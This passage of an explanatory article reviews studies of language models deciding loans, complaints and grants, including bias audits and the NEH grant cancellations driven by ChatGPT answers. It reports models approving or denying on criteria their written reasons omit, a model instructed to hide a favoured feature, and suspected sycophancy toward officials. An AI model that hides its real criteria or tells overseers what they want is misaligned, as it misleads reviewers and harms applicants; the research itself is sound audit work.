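This is the logistic regression formula with the difference between two rewards in place of z. If two answers about Ben's application have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater prefers the first. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is 1.31 and training moves the two rewards closer together. The developers then train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences.

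The label in this step records which answer a rater preferred. A rater who compares two verdicts on Ben can see which is clearer, more polite or more careful about race, but not whether Ben would repay. If raters tend to prefer cautious answers, the model may also become more cautious about lending, even though nobody asked the raters to set lending policy.

The last ingredient is the prompt, which contains the application and the instruction. The model calculates a score for every token that could come next. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked all of them except the two permitted answers, so the decision came down to a comparison:

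approve if score("approve") > score("deny")

P("approve") = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score("approve") − score("deny"))))

If Ben's application gets 4.2 for "approve" and 3.0 for "deny", the difference is 1.2, which gives "approve" a probability of 77%, and Ben gets the loan. The invented lender's own model gave Ben a 75% chance of repaying, but the similarity is a coincidence, because the 77% is the probability of a word and nobody has compared it with whether borrowers repaid. The gain on a good loan and the loss on a bad one don't affect the decision unless the prompt mentions them. Choosing the word with the higher score sets the cutoff at 50%, which was far too lenient for this lender even when the scores were real default probabilities.

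When there is no numerical cutoff to set, the wording of the prompt determines how strict the model is. A model told to approve only applicants who can clearly repay will probably refuse some people it would have approved if told to refuse only hopeless cases.

### Deposits that "could be" foreign

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as assistants to mortgage officers, a role in which some firms already use them. The models answered questions about invented bank statements and loan applications. The best model scored about 81%, with partial credit for incomplete lists.

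One experiment added a deposit whose description contained only a name and the words "ACH credit" (ACH is the American network for bank transfers). The researchers then asked the models which deposits, if any, "could be of foreign origin". The table shows averages over the seven models for deposits from people.

| Name on the deposit | Listed as possibly foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
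| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the original script | 92.4% |

The phrase "could be" requires little evidence, and a name in Arabic script may be weak evidence of where a payment came from. But an English name could belong to somebody in London or Sydney, and three of the models never listed one. A lender that asks for extra documents about foreign deposits would therefore ask some applicants for them mainly because of who had sent them money.

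Running the question again would not catch many such errors. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong with a second set of documents when it had got it wrong with the first set as when it had got it right. Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from consistent false beliefs rather than chance.

### Changing only the applicant

Most audits of lending by language models submit the same application several times and change only the applicant's apparent race or sex, and their results conflict. In one of the first such studies of mortgages, Donald Bowen and colleagues varied the race and credit score on real applications. The models they tested recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the gaps were largest for people with low credit scores.

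Tripathy and Buckmann found almost no racial gap in language models' mortgage approvals. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white Americans. The final version of Gemma 3, after preference training, approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the white name and 10 favouring the Black name. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two other models that anyone can download, showed similarly small gaps.

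For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models, using names that suggested six combinations of race and sex. None of the lending results passed their test for a consistent difference between groups. Four of the hiring results did, and in each, names suggesting white men had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

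Morla and colleagues also corrected an error in their earlier draft. A model often gives slightly different scores when it receives the same application twice, so an audit has to compare any gap between groups with this noise. The draft compared the spread of scores across six names with the difference between two repeated runs. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so if repeated runs differ by 4 points, six names will typically span 9 points even when the model ignores names. The draft found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial discrimination, but nearly all of it came from comparing six scores with two.

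The age of the models probably explains part of the conflict. Developers have trained newer models to avoid discrimination, and Tripathy and Buckmann cite studies in which this training overcorrected. The prompt also matters. Tripathy and Buckmann used an automated search to find instructions that never asked for racial bias but made the same Gemma model approve far fewer Black applicants.

Another reason is how many applications are close to the line between approval and refusal. Suppose a name lowers the "approve" score by 0.2 relative to the "deny" score. An application whose "approve" score was higher by 3 still gets approved, and only those where it was higher by less than 0.2 become refusals. An audit of clear-cut cases will find nothing, while one with many doubtful applicants may find a large gap. This fits the pattern that Bowen and colleagues saw among people with low credit scores.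 It also limits what Morla and colleagues can rule out, because their lending test used 12 profiles and would probably miss an effect that changed 3% of approvals.

### Equal decisions, unequal insides

Gemma treated white-named and Black-named applications evenly, but its internal calculations still distinguished between them. At each of its 48 layers, the model represents an application as a long list of numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the numbers for each white-named application from those for the matching Black-named one and averaged the results. The size of this average difference grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

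To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the model's internal numbers while it processed 32 white-named applications it had approved. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. The difference from a late layer, which was larger, had the same effect at 10 times its size. Subtracting the difference while the model processed Black-named applications changed few decisions. Differences between two sets of names from the same racial group also had much less effect, so changing a name does not by itself explain the result. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, decisions on Black-named applications were easier to flip.

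The experiment shows that Gemma keeps information about race in a form that can change its decisions. It does not show that Gemma treats real applicants unequally, because no lender would alter a model's internal numbers like this. The prompt search shows why the finding matters in practice, as does another test in which a small amount of extra training produced a strong bias against Black applicants. A lender that audits a model once and later rewrites the prompt or retrains the model can't rely on the old result.

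### Criteria missing from the explanation

A language model can write out reasons for its decision, which a points card cannot, and a loan officer might take those reasons for the full list of criteria. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, checked this with seven models and 2,500 invented loan applications:

1. A language model read a small sample of the applications and suggested features that might influence a decision.
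2. Software rewrote the applications in two versions, such as one with signs of fluent English and one without.
3. The model under test decided on both versions and wrote out its reasoning.
4. The researchers recorded an unstated criterion if the feature shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

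| What the model favoured without citing it | Models | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 (two sizes), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 (two sizes) | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Female applicants | five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Ethnic minority applicants | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |

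Two applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, and neither explanation cited religion. The explanation for the refusal described the applicant's debt relative to income as a decisive problem, while the one for the approval described the same figure as outweighed by other strengths. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who read only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

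The effect of an applicant's fluency in English may matter most for lenders, because few audits test for it. Fluency is a poor guide to whether somebody can afford a loan, but it is closely tied to where they grew up. Rotterdam's welfare model used Dutch language skills similarly.

These differences are small, and some may be artefacts of the rewriting. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the candidate features because the two versions also differed in other ways, and a few flawed ones probably remained. Still, the method seems able to find real cases, since it detected 85% of the features that the researchers had secretly instructed a model to favour while hiding that it did so.

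Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's likely ethnicity and then called it irrelevant to the loan. Mentioning a feature does not necessarily make a model's explanation more informative, since only comparing its decisions on two versions of the application that differ in that feature can show whether the feature mattered.

### The same complaint in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, studied writing style in more depth, using complaints about financial companies from an American public database. Two language models rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles each, imitating people of different ages, education, social status and places, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. They were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. (The two GPT models had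 also done the rewriting.)

Complaints that seemed to come from older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but the share receiving money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, depending on the system.

Both results can hold because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. If 25 of 1,000 people get money only when they write like a graduate and 20 get it only when they don't, the gap is 0.5 percentage points, but 45 people's payments depend on their style. An audit that compares only group averages would miss most of these cases.

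Facts still mattered far more than style. The difference between a version with a documented bank error and one that blamed the customer was 49 to 387 times the largest style gap. Some rewrites changed a fact as well as the style. One AI checker found a material change in 3.3% of rewrites, and another in 11.7%. Decisions differed almost as often among the rewrites that passed the checks as among all rewrites.

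The prompt also included the historical payment rate, about 3% of complaints. GPT-4o-mini still awarded money in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 11.4%, so an agency that writes its budget into a prompt can't assume the decisions will stay within it.

### Telling the model to do better

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence telling the model to ignore race or to decide without bias. This substantially reduced the gaps that Bowen and colleagues found. But Morla and colleagues cite a hiring study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which such instructions worked on simple examples but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. A lender should therefore test the instruction on complete application files, the kind it will use.

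Asking models to reason before deciding has had mixed results. Morla and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning with one of the same length that did not, and saw no clear difference, though their samples were small. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unstated criteria in QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, as in a similar model without that training. They found smaller effects in hiring than Karvonen and Marks did with the same résumés, and think reasoning may have helped reduce these effects, though reasoning can reduce a bias without revealing it.

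In the closest test of explicit criteria, which seem a more promising approach, Toles and colleagues let the models consult the written guide of Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders and sets standards for them. Accuracy stayed the same or fell. The guide mostly covers procedure and rarely settles questions such as whether a monthly transfer to a roommate counts as rent. Giving the models a short definition of the disputed term would probably be a fairer test.

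Toles and colleagues had more success with a stricter threshold. They asked the models to rate their confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5, and kept only those rated 5. The gap between English and other names fell from 58 to 33 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5 no longer listed any of the personal names as foreign. But GPT-5.5 also missed at least one correct item on 7.7% of transaction questions, up from 1.3%, because the stricter threshold led it to list fewer transactions overall.

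Priest tried to remove differences in style by having GPT-4o-mini first rewrite every complaint in the same plain style and then decide on the rewritten version. This reduced the gap in its decisions by 94% for education and 87% for social status, and the decisions still depended on the facts. For Jev, the same treatment reversed the gaps by age and education. It also did not reliably make individual decisions more stable, since a standardised complaint is still one of many possible wordings.

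### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

In the best-documented public case, officials did not define the main term in their prompt. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American agency that funds research, archives and education. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal judge's ruling in the lawsuit, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

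In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) with no experience awarding grants, took over the review.

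Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the organisations that sued, says in its brief, *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the list of search words did not include "white" or "heterosexual". Fox testified that this list played no part in the final selection, but the judge still counted keyword searches among DOGE's methods.

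Fox then used ChatGPT to check the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". For each one, Fox pasted in the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and testified to not knowing how ChatGPT understood it.

Several features of this procedure made a yes more likely or harder to correct. The words "at all" set about the lowest possible bar for a yes. A language model writes from left to right, so a visible explanation that comes after the yes or no cannot have influenced that answer. Fox asked ChatGPT only about grants that staff had cleared and simply marked as DEI those that staff had flagged, so ChatGPT's answers could only add grants to the list.

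The model classified a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a history of American women in Paris as DEI. It did the same for a project to recover ancient religious writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that it would give insight into "Jewish thought". For a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes, the model's explanation summarised the project and ended with "#DEI", without naming any connection.

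McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated questions that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible because preference training rewards answers people like, and people often like answers that agree with them. But nobody tested it, for example by asking the same question about grants that the officials wanted to keep. The words "at all" in the question are enough to explain ChatGPT's answers for many of the grants.

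### What the numbers count

People writing about the case can easily confuse the grants that ChatGPT flagged with those that the government cancelled. The first two figures in the table come from the plaintiffs' brief and the others from the court's opinion.

| Group of grants | Number |
|---|---|
| Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Grants on the combined "DEI" list, from staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers | 1,057 |
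| Grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists | about 1,477 |
| Grants from the Biden years that survived | about 40 |

None of these figures is the number of times ChatGPT answered yes. The government cancelled about 97% of the grants, but that figure covers the whole operation. At least 420 of the grants on the "to cancel" lists were not on the DEI list. An NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to end grants just because they didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

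A no from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. At least 105 of its 1,162 answers were not a yes, assuming every yes went onto the combined list, but only about 40 grants of any kind survived. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and later testified that some of them made no sense.

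The letters told grantees that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda, and did not mention ChatGPT or DEI. The first 27 documents that the government gave the court also contained nothing about ChatGPT. The prompt became known only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

### The defence and the ruling

The government argued that the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, and that McDonald had made the final decisions. It also argued that the case was a contract dispute that belonged in a different court. On May 7, 2026, McMahon rejected these arguments and ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority to choose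 which grants to end.

None of these grounds bans the use of a language model. A careful definition of DEI might have spared the plastics project, but it would not have given Fox and Cavanaugh the authority they lacked. It could also have made the discrimination against certain viewpoints more consistent.

The court certified the affected grantees as a class, ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and permanently barred it from enforcing them, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. The order does not require immediate payment (Reader Supported News, *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*). Just after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal (Free Speech Center, *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*).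 The agency has since begun to restore the grants, according to the centre's page on the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.
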